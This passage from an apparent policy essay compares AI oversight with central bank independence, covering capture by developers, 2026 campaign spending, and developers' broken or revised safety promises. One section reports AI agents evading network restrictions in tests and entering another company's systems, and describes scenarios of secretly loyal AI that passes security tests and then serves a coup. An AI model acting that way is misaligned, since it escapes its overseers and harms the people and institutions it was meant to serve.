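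One way to distinguish the two problems is therefore to look at what officials do before anyone depends on a system. An administration that opposes strict rules even at that stage either doesn't believe the warnings or gives them little weight. Trump's posts suggest that he mainly doesn't believe them. The remedy would then be officials closer to the voters, and insulating an overseer from politics could remove a source of pressure for more safety.

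The polls don't rule out time inconsistency, however, because they measure what people want before they face an actual choice. Americans strongly disliked inflation in the 1970s and got it anyway. Similarly, people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast may object when the government switches off a system their employer relies on.

It is also unclear how much AI affects votes. The Associated Press called AI a political liability for Trump before the November 2026 midterm elections, and Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, accused the president of neglecting the issue. But voters' worries included data centres, jobs and children's education, and a candidate could respond to all of those by opposing a local building project, without giving anyone the power to block a dangerous model. Voters who are seriously worried about AI may still choose a candidate because of food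 prices.

### The election calendar

The electoral version of the monetary argument makes a prediction about timing. Governments should loosen policy shortly before an election, when the benefits are visible, and leave the costs until afterwards. The main decisions on AI came at these points:

| Decision | Date | Time until the next election | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US renames its AI Safety Institute | June 2025 | 17 months | Looser |
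| European Commission proposes delaying the high-risk rules | November 2025 | About 3½ years | Looser |
| US restricts Anthropic's models | June 2026 | Under 5 months | Tighter |
| Trump rejects new guardrails | September 2026 | 7 weeks | Looser, in words |
| White House obtains pledges to hire safety auditors | December 2026 | 23 months | Slightly tighter |

The record only partly fits an election cycle. In the last two rows, the president dismissed the dangers before the midterms and his staff asked companies for more safety work afterwards. But the government had tightened controls that summer, during the same campaign, and the testing framework it finalised in August was still operating in October. Trump's September posts went against what most voters told pollsters, so if he was trying to win votes with them, he must have been relying on growth and share prices rather than on opinions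 about AI.

The European decision fits even less well. Both new deadlines fall before the next European Parliament elections, in 2029. A legislator who wanted to delay the costs until after the election would have picked a later date.

Five decisions are far too few to test this kind of theory. Dziuda and Pflueger studied 91 elections, and several of their results were still uncertain. Electoral pressure on AI policy may well be real, but so far there's little sign that it varies with the timing of elections.

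### Whether the state is the greater danger

Others conclude from events like the June curbs that governments are more dangerous than the companies they want to control. The economist Tyler Cowen took this view in March 2026, three months before the curbs. In Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance*, he writes that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government, whichever administration is in power. He still wants the government to interfere in permanent but limited ways, because he expects it to "lunge" and take over everything if officials feel they have no control. He wants this interference to do some good for safety and give them a feeling of control without too much actual control.

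The June curbs fit his prediction fairly well. The voluntary framework was ten days old and not yet in operation, so officials who wanted to stop a model used export law. But they lifted the curbs after 18 days, which falls far short of taking over the industry. His post is very short and doesn't explain why companies deserve more trust.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, gives a more specific reason to fear the state. He argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president, who could dismiss the head of any new AI agency at any time. Gadinis therefore reads Trump's post about a strong president as a warning about what such an agency would become. His argument would apply to a president of either party, including one who wanted to use safety rules against a company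 that had supported the other party.

The obvious reply is that Americans who dislike how their government treats AI can elect another one, but they can't vote out an AI company's board. The polls strengthen this reply, because they suggest that voters would push officials towards more caution, which commercial competition is unlikely to do. Milton Friedman, who also distrusted governments, opposed central bank independence out of a similar concern for accountability to voters.

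The strength of this reply depends on what voters can see. In June they saw a model become unavailable and two incompatible explanations of why, and the testing framework that followed was still unpublished in September. Elections are a poor check on decisions that nobody outside the government can evaluate. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and grounded in technical facts. Levy and Spiller found that investors in telephone companies needed something similar. If officials had to publish their reasons for blocking a model, with a short delay if the details would help attackers, voters could judge the officials and the company could challenge those reasons in court.

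## How developers can bend an overseer

Like elected officials, developers might want a lenient AI overseer. They have the most to lose from a strict one, and they know far more about their systems than any inspector does. If developers are the main threat, long terms and protection from the president won't be enough.

### A race between learning and influence

Callander describes AI regulation as a race, because officials may lose the power to act before they have learned enough. He assumes, as Gans does, that they learn mainly by watching people use AI. The industry therefore has to grow before officials can learn much, and that growth also gives it political strength.

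An industry's political strength depends on more than its size. Callander follows the economist Mancur Olson in arguing that politicians respond to groups that can deliver votes, so opinion polls are a poor guide to what politicians will do. An industry can deliver votes directly if many people work in it or for its suppliers and customers. It also helps if the public likes its message and if it has money to spend on campaigns. Location counts too. In American elections, for example, a thousand jobs in a closely contested state matter more to a politician than a thousand in a safe one. Developers employ few people for their size, so their obvious strength is money.

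Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials can identify the harm once 60 million people use AI at work, but the industry can block any new law once 40 million do. The industry could then block a law before officials had identified the harm. Halving the industry's growth would double the time to reach both thresholds without changing their order. Delay would help only if officials could use the time to learn in other ways, such as laboratory research. Otherwise, they have to change one of the thresholds. Testing models before release might let them learn from fewer users. Callander concentrates on making it harder for the industry to turn its growth into political power.

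One of his remedies is an independent agency. Congress could still overrule it, but the Senate's supermajority rules make that difficult. He acknowledges that the industry might capture the agency, but thinks this is less likely if Congress acts early and creates a new agency dedicated to AI. He asks how different finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s instead of after them. A more modest option is to give an existing agency clear authority over AI in advance, because companies will otherwise seek out the friendliest agency.

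Callander's other remedy is to keep the ingredients of political power in separate companies. A law could, for example, separate the part of the industry with the most money from the part with many employees and a popular product. At best, the industry would split politically, and companies would reveal what they know as they lobbied against each other. This is in some tension with Callander and Li's 2024 working paper, which found that officials have more trouble getting firms to reveal what they know about harms when the market is more competitive.

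### How capture works

*Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of regulatory capture as any process through which special interests affect what the state does. That seems too broad, because it would include a company persuading officials with a correct argument. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term only for cases where the public loses out. Capture in this sense is closer to what people worry about, but it is also harder to prove. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned that a rule isn't evidence of capture just because an industry likes it, since it may also be a good rule.

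For AI, the most important way to bend an overseer is probably to withhold information that only the developer has, because this works even on an overseer whom nobody can bribe. In the flood-plain example, an overseer who counted harm at 1.5 times the public's weight would block a system that was worth 10 and did harm of 12, even though blocking it meant a loss of 4. If the developer leaves out its worst test results, so that she expects harm of only 9, she counts this as 13.5. Release then looks like a loss of 3.5, which is smaller than the loss from blocking, so she allows it. An overseer with a weight of 1.6 would still block it, but she would also block the system whose unavoidable harm was 10, which the public is better off having. If the developer could hide all but 1 of the harm, only an overseer who blocked everything would stop it.

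The overseer can respond by approving nothing until she has seen the full results and by treating any missing result as bad news. This should work reasonably well with a developer that needs her approval, provided she knows which tests it ran.

A company can also overwhelm an overseer with information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture", in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage from the volume of technical material they submit. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and found few. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is mildly reassuring about public comments,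 but the study did not cover what companies say in private meetings or what they leave out.

Developers can also influence an overseer through jobs. *Law Proofing the Future* cites Dal Bó's observation that agencies often hire from the industries they regulate, which may bias them. Few people can test an advanced model well, and developers can usually pay them more than a government can, so many testers will have worked for a developer or will hope to. That hope needn't make a tester lenient, because she might try to impress a future employer by finding a flaw its own staff had missed. But she has less reason to be tough about what happens next, such as whether the flaw should delay the release.

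Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook even if nobody offers them anything. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI set or helped set many of the standards used by the American and British safety institutes. Both governments had a decent reason to ask the companies for help, since hardly anyone else knew how to test these models. But officials who learn what "safe" means from developers may never think to ask questions that the developers haven't raised.

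Funding gives developers more direct influence over an overseer. Unlike the Fed, an AI overseer would have no income of its own, so it would depend on Congress, which developers lobby, or on the developers themselves. A levy fixed by law needn't weaken oversight much, but if developers can choose who tests their models and pay for each test, a strict tester loses customers. The government as a whole may also depend on the developers. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that it relies on them for its own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes.

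Lobbying and litigation often work together. Tran and colleagues cite research by Susan Webb Yackee and others which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments they mean to reject, especially from well-resourced groups, so that a judge can't say they ignored them. If so, the prospect of a lawsuit takes up officials' time even when nobody sues, which could hurt an overseer with only 30 days to test a model. But the right to sue also protects companies from arbitrary decisions.

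AI policy experts name some of these channels more often than others. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, of whom 15 named agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems officials discuss, and 13 named advocacy, which includes lobbying.

### What campaign money bought in 2026

The 2026 midterm elections tested what developers' money can do in public. Much of it went through super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. A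 rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), or $79 million according to another tracker. In Gage's count, groups that favour regulation spent more than their opponents, $44.4 million against $27.9 million. These totals leave out some of the industry's spending. Leading the Future has an affiliate that doesn't have to disclose its donors and presents opposition to strict rules as a grassroots cause, according to Citation Needed's tracker.

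The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the competitive race on which Leading the Future spent the most was in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind a Republican Senate candidate. She also lost, to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

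The industry's money may even have backfired. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that, by late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

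But a group's win rate can be poor evidence of its influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The same caution applies to a group that favours AI regulation, which won all six of its races in a year when Democrats took control of Congress and most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more of them named issues such as corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear.

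This fits poorly with Callander's model, in which an industry gains political strength as it grows. AI companies had plenty of money in 2026, but their growth put data centres near people who didn't want them, which weakened the industry's message. Officials may therefore have longer to act than he fears.

Still, elections test only the most visible kind of influence. Voters can reject a local data centre, but they don't vote on how many failed tests should delay a model. The Texas Tribune (2026) noticed that some AI-funded advertisements in Texas didn't mention AI. A candidate who wins with the help of such an advertisement can later favour its funders in a clause that few voters will read. White also thinks that much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, which influences votes even when the groups spend nothing. If the same is true of AI groups,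 the November defeats matter mainly because they make lawmakers less afraid of those groups.

### Who would defend an AI overseer?

Central banks have enemies too, particularly when they raise interest rates and people lose their jobs. Posen (1995) argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that a law can't protect a central bank at such times unless some powerful group is willing to defend it. He thinks that group is the financial sector. He cites evidence that unexpected inflation hurt American banks' share prices more than most others between 1962 and 1985. Banks also talk to central bankers constantly, hire them when they leave and suggest candidates to replace them.

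In another industry, people would call those contacts capture. Posen quotes the economist Susanne Lohmann, who suggested that a government could get Rogoff's conservative central banker by choosing one from the banking sector, or by deliberately letting the financial community capture her. Bankers dislike inflation more than the public does, so their influence makes a central banker stricter about it. Perhaps the most important difference between the two cases is that developers generally want a more lenient overseer, so the same meetings and job offers would push her the wrong way.

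Posen also predicted that banks would defend a central bank more strongly where it doesn't supervise them. A bank that is fighting the central bank over its own loans has less reason to defend the central bank's independence, and may try to weaken it. An AI overseer therefore needs allies who are harmed when AI goes wrong, can act together and aren't overseen by it.

Insurers have some reason to care about the overseer. If a new model makes it easier to break into hospital computers, insurers that cover hospitals may have to pay. There are few enough large insurers to organise, and assessing risk is their business. But an insurer can raise its prices or stop covering losses from AI when a policy comes up for renewal, whereas a bank that has made a 20-year loan at a fixed rate cannot raise the rate when inflation rises. Insurers would have more reason to care about the overseer if the law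 required developers to buy insurance against the harm their models do.

Banks are obvious targets for AI-assisted theft, and they are used to dealing with regulators. Investors, however, have a lot of money that depends on the AI industry's growth. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements worth up to $517 billion for computing power in the 11 months to August 2026. Anyone who helped finance such agreements would stand to lose money if an overseer blocked the models whose revenue was meant to cover them.

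Software users outnumber all of these groups, but each user has little to gain from a political campaign and can leave the work to others. Users also have conflicting interests. A hospital wants both protection from hackers and the cheap new model that reads its scans. In the flood-plain example, an official gives in because of businesses like this.

Rival developers are an overseer's best-informed possible allies, and at least one is already spending money on politics. The industry has split politically much as Callander hoped, with donors linked to OpenAI on one side and Anthropic on the other. A developer that takes safety seriously gains if an overseer holds its competitors to the same standard. But the overseer would regulate that developer too, so Posen's reasoning suggests that the developer's support would weaken whenever its own models were in trouble.

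That leaves the people who voted against data centres. They are numerous and live in many places, but people who object to a nearby data centre won't necessarily defend an official who blocks an AI model.

None of these groups combines the motive, organisation and expertise that banks have for opposing inflation. If Posen was even partly right that independence needs such support, an AI overseer would need legal protection at least as strong as a central banker's, and would gain less independence from it.

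### Executives who don't need permission

An overseer who can block the sale of a model has leverage over a developer that wants to sell it, but the person who runs the company may not need a sale. If the company builds a system that would let whoever controls it overpower rivals or even a government, an executive with sole command of it could use it inside the company and never apply to release it. Fines wouldn't deter him much either, because shareholders would pay them and he might expect to be beyond the law's reach before they were due.

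*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how one person or a very small group might use advanced AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs many people to help, and those people can refuse or warn others. Advanced AI could remove that obstacle by doing their work. In the paper's scenarios, the leader of an AI project might build systems that are secretly loyal to him, such as military robots that pass their security tests and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. He might instead keep the best system to himself and use it for hacking, persuasion, weapons design and planning to gain power gradually.

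A conservative delegate offers little protection against this. Her preferences help her refuse a minister who asks for lower interest rates, but they don't help against the executive, who doesn't ask her for anything. Central bankers rarely face this problem in monetary policy. They can measure inflation from prices in thousands of shops, which no single company can hide, and a higher interest rate raises the cost of borrowing without anyone inspecting each borrower.

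No executive is publicly known to have tried anything like this, but outsiders know mostly what the companies tell them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how AI agents at OpenAI got around network restrictions during tests and training between May and July 2026, and broke into parts of another company's systems. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth. Nobody seems to have been plotting in either case, but if a company's own engineers can miss the significance of such traffic for two months, an outside inspector would struggle to find something an executive was trying to hide.

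In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman made the same commitment. That would be a large improvement if it happens, though an executive hiding a system from most of his employees would hide it from the evaluators too. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

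Davidson and his colleagues want companies to audit systems for secret loyalties and to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that nobody has sole command. Neither measure has much to do with how cautious the overseer is. They see a danger in heads of government as well as company executives. A head of government could use loyal AI systems to replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an order, and an overseer who answered to that person might help to hide it.

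### Pressure that arrives through politicians

Developers can influence an overseer indirectly by persuading the people she answers to. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the companies developing the largest models. Large parts of the technology industry campaigned against it. Eight Democratic members of Congress then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that they were "very concerned" about its effect on California's innovation economy, and he vetoed it. The AI Now Institute treats this as politicians giving in to the industry. The letter doesn't prove that, because members of Congress from California have their own reasons to care about the state's largest industry, and outsiders can't easily tell a politician who gives in to a company from one who agrees with it.

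A developer can also change what an honest official wants without lobbying anyone. In the flood-plain example, an ordinary official blocks the unsafe system as long as the public loses less than 2 from the block. Suppose few businesses use the system, so the loss would be only 1. The developer could offer free early access until enough businesses depended on the system to push the loss above 2. The official would then allow it because blocking it would be worse for the public, not because anyone had captured her. The developer would have deliberately created the time inconsistency. If it chose its early customers in closely contested states, elected officials would feel the pressure even sooner.

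When developers put pressure on an overseer through politicians, legal protection from politicians also protects her from developers. This is the reasoning behind Callander's independent agency. But developers who can no longer get what they want from a president or a senator have more reason to try to influence the overseer and her staff directly. The political appointments that Ioannidou and colleagues found at central banks may be a similar response to legal protection.

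### Companies that ask for rules

Developers often say they want regulation, but some have opposed specific legislation. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later, as the AI Now Institute points out, OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047. Anthropic also opposed the bill at first. After amendments, it wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain.

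Leading the Future says it wants rules too. One of its strategists, Zac Moffatt, told Fox News that it supports candidates who understand the need for a national framework. Companies can fairly complain about having to follow 50 different sets of rules. But if Congress overrides state laws before passing a strong federal one, the country ends up with fewer rules than it started with. The network's spending suggests that it was in more of a hurry to get rid of state rules than to pass federal ones. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aims as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them, and the network spent heavily against Bores.

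Anthropic's record is better evidence that a developer can really want stricter rules. It gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections, and Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network. Developers also have a selfish reason to want an overseer. In September the heads of several leading companies said that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company that is cautious alone loses ground to its rivals, but it might lose very little if an overseer made them equally cautious.

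Even a sincere company is likely to favour rules that suit its own methods. Callander expects the first companies in a market to lobby for technical standards that fit what they already do. Newcomers then have a reason to imitate them, even if another approach would have been better. Such a standard could keep out a safer design along with the reckless ones. An overseer who receives such a proposal could first ask which of the company's own past models the proposed rule would have stopped.

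## Whether developers can bind themselves

Since 2023, several developers have promised to hold back if their systems became too dangerous. These promises look more like Kydland and Prescott's problem than most government decisions about AI do, because the same company makes the promise, benefits from it and later bears the burden of keeping it.

### A promise to stop

Suppose a developer promises to pause if its next system becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. The promise attracts safety-minded researchers, reassures customers and gives legislators a reason to be lenient. Using invented numbers, say those benefits are worth a total of 4 to the company, pausing would cost it 12, and there is a one-in-four chance that it will have to pause. The expected cost is 3, so the promise is worth making.

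If the dangerous system arrives, though, the company will already have hired the researchers and avoided the law. It would then lose 5 by breaking the promise, through resignations and bad publicity. That is much less than 12, so it breaks the promise. People who foresee this will give the company nothing for its promise, so it ends up with 0 instead of 1. This passes the three-part test for time inconsistency, since the company's goals are the same throughout.

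People seem to act on these promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Policymakers may respond too. Caputo (2024) notes in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that the industry argued for self-regulation when it opposed California's SB 1047, and that the governor's veto rested partly on such arguments.

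### What the companies wrote, and what they changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

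By contrast, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone.

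Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it did so before reaching the levels of danger where the old promise would have been hardest to keep. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause, and neither fact reduces the loss to someone who took a job because of that commitment. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz) reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by developers worthless. If so, the change also made other companies' promises less valuable.

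In April 2025 OpenAI wrote an exception into its policy, saying that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Using an announced exception doesn't break a promise, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The clause also means that a careless rival's release could lead OpenAI to weaken its requirements, which Anthropic's 2023 footnote was meant to prevent.

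Google's case has less to do with catastrophes. After employees protested against a military project in 2018, the company said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* reports that Google removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Employees who had stayed because of the promise had already given the company years of work. But a company's leaders and their goals can change in seven years, so the reversal may reflect new goals rather than time inconsistency.

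Developers have kept some promises too. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, as its policy required. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than the one before. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. The company has also admitted small failures, such as completing one set of tests three days late. This work did not require Anthropic to stop. In the example, a company keeps any promise if it loses less than 5 by doing so, so a good record on easy promises is weak evidence that it would keep a much harder one.

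### Rivals or second thoughts

Much of what a developer loses by pausing may be its position relative to rivals. Suppose the developer in the example would lose only 4 by pausing if every other developer had to pause as well. That is less than the 5 it would lose by breaking its promise, so it would pause without anyone forcing it to. Now suppose it would still lose 7 by pausing, perhaps because it needs the revenue from its next system. It would then break its promise even if its rivals had to pause too.

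Suppose one company is tempted to break its promise because it fears its rivals, and another because it would rather have the revenue. Both face time inconsistency if, when they made their promises, they could foresee what they would lose by keeping them. A rule that reliably stopped the rivals would be enough for the first company to keep its promise, but someone would have to enforce the second company's promise against it.

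*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) separates the two problems in a model of when to release a system. Waiting makes a system better and safer, but the first company to release takes more of the market. Suppose the first company gets 60% of it, future profits lose 10% of their value a year, and each year of work removes about 63% of a system's remaining flaws. By Qi's formulas, a developer without rivals would wait about 2.4 years. Two competing developers would each release after about 0.7 years, because neither can credibly promise to wait.

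With a weight of 1 on harm, society would prefer developers to wait about 2.6 years, so nearly all of the rush comes from competition. With a weight of 10, society would prefer a wait of 3.3 years, and even a developer without rivals would release almost a year too early. The model assumes that a better system is also safer, which is plausible for ordinary defects but much less so for a system whose abilities are themselves the danger.

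Anthropic's 2026 rewrite looks mostly like a response to rivals, but the footnote shows that it already knew about rivals in 2023. It seems to have learned since then that governments weren't going to make the rest of the industry follow any time soon, which is partly a legitimate reason to change course. It could have made its promise depend on other companies' behaviour from the start, but that would probably have impressed recruits and legislators less.

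An earlier revision is harder to blame on rivals. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and it put the stricter safeguards into effect that month. The company called the revision minor. One would expect a company with second thoughts to loosen a standard shortly before having to meet it, but a company that had simply learned what was feasible might do the same.

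The current policy offers a way to tell these motives apart. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It makes a similar promise for when all its closest competitors have strong safeguards. A company whose only motive is fear of its rivals should therefore slow down once it is well ahead of them. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. But a company can be winning without being far ahead, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is.

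### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI once had something close to a conservative delegate. Its nonprofit board was supposed to put humanity's benefit ahead of profit, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. By October 2024, according to Caputo, almost half of the company's safety researchers had left.

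The OpenAI dispute shows the limits of legal power inside a company. Rogoff's central banker is safe as long as overruling her would do the government more harm than good. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Sam Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last without losing the employees, which would have left them little to govern. The dispute wasn't about a particular danger threshold, so it doesn't show what the board would have done about a dangerous system.

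When Caputo wrote, OpenAI was planning to give up this structure for a more ordinary one. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 went less far than he had feared. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company, though it owns only about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. The board kept its formal role, but it is unclear whether directors would use their power again, knowing what happened in 2023. The commitment to the attorneys general is probably worth more than most of OpenAI's other safety promises, because those officials can take the company to court.

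### Safety teams with an agency's protections

Caputo proposes giving safety teams inside developers some of the Federal Reserve's protections. His example is OpenAI, whose Preparedness Team in 2024 tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. That group decided whether to take a case to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive chose its members after consulting the board, the members changed every year, and OpenAI's policy did not protect them from removal. The board therefore relied on people the chief executive had chosen to tell it when to overrule him.

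Under Caputo's proposal, members would need the board's approval to be appointed, would report directly to the board, and would have protection from removal. A separate fund that didn't depend on the company's growth would pay for their work.

This would probably get more bad news to the directors. But board approval is a safeguard only if the board is independent of the chief executive, and OpenAI's chief executive had just outlasted a board that tried to dismiss him.

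A company's rule is also much easier to repeal than the Fed's protection, which only Congress can take away. A company's directors can usually change an internal policy at their next meeting. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the scaling policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. McCallum's objection that delegation only relocates the commitment problem is therefore stronger for companies. A company could put the protections into employment contracts, but it could still remove people by buying out their contracts.

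The protections are weakest when the company's survival is at stake. A central banker who keeps interest rates high may cause a recession, but the country will survive it. A developer that pauses for a year might run out of money or sell itself to a less careful rival. Even conscientious directors could then decide that overruling the safety team was the responsible choice. Separate funding protects the team's salaries, but many members may also own shares in the company. Caputo himself accepts that outside regulation would still be necessary.

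Since he wrote, the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling has weakened the model in government, but it doesn't stop companies from adopting the same protections. Anthropic has moved a little in his direction. Since February 2026, its board and the Trust have had to approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the same risks anyway. In April, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The outside evaluators Amodei promised in September have started work inside the company. These changes mostly give more power to the people who check the safety team's work. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy still make the ordinary decisions together.

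### Someone else to hold the promise

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So a developer can pause voluntarily, at least when the pause is short and investors don't mind. But Anthropic's policy leaves the company to decide whether to pause or continue.

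Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. A regulator could extend it, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the plan. Anthropic will try only 14 days on its own. Amodei thinks even this would prevent a new model from going straight to work on its successor. Still, the gap suggests that Anthropic would accept a good deal more restraint if its rivals had to accept it too. (A company can also safely ask for a strict law that it doesn't expect to pass.)

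An overseer with power over every developer could help with both problems in the example. She could make rivals pause, which would reduce the cost of pausing from 12 to 4. The developer would then keep its promise, people would have a reason to believe it, and the promise would be worth 3 to the company instead of nothing. If the cost fell only to 7, she could order the developer to pause, and the promise would be worth 2.25. Companies would struggle to arrange a joint pause themselves. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In Qi's model, voluntary promises can hold if everyone can see them and detect cheating. The evaluators inside Anthropic might provide some of that, but they are there because Anthropic invited them.

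California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but a developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. An overseer would be a better commitment device if a developer needed her permission to weaken its promise. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested a law letting a federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted. Such a pause would come before any business depended on the new model, so an official would have less reason to give way than in the flood-plain example.

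A developer's leaders might want such an overseer because they are worried about their own systems and don't trust themselves to stop when they should. Her authority would also let a chief executive tell impatient shareholders that the law left him no choice. The leading company has a less admirable reason, since a slower race helps it stay ahead. Karpf suspects that letting the industry set its own pace would have the same effect, and some of the online commenters InfoQ quotes accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting the government to protect them from competition.

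A commitment device works on a company whatever its motives for wanting one, but these motives affect which kind of overseer it will ask for. A leading developer that mainly wants to protect its position will prefer rules it can easily change. One that wants to bind itself needs an overseer it can't dismiss, although after the export controls of June 2026 it could reasonably ask for limits on the overseer's other powers. Developers that are behind have less reason to agree, because a pause could keep them behind, so voluntary oversight would leave out some of the rivals that the others fear.

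## Whether a cautious AI overseer could be chosen and held to its task

In the flood-plain example, an overseer decides correctly on both systems if she weights harm about 1.17 to 1.4 times as heavily as the public does. Someone has to find such an overseer, and she has to stay as strict as she was when appointed. Both are fairly easy to achieve with Rogoff's central banker. Wage-setters know her views before they sign their contracts, a statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month, and shoppers can tell when she has failed. Much less of this information would be available about an AI overseer.

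### Reading an appointee's caution

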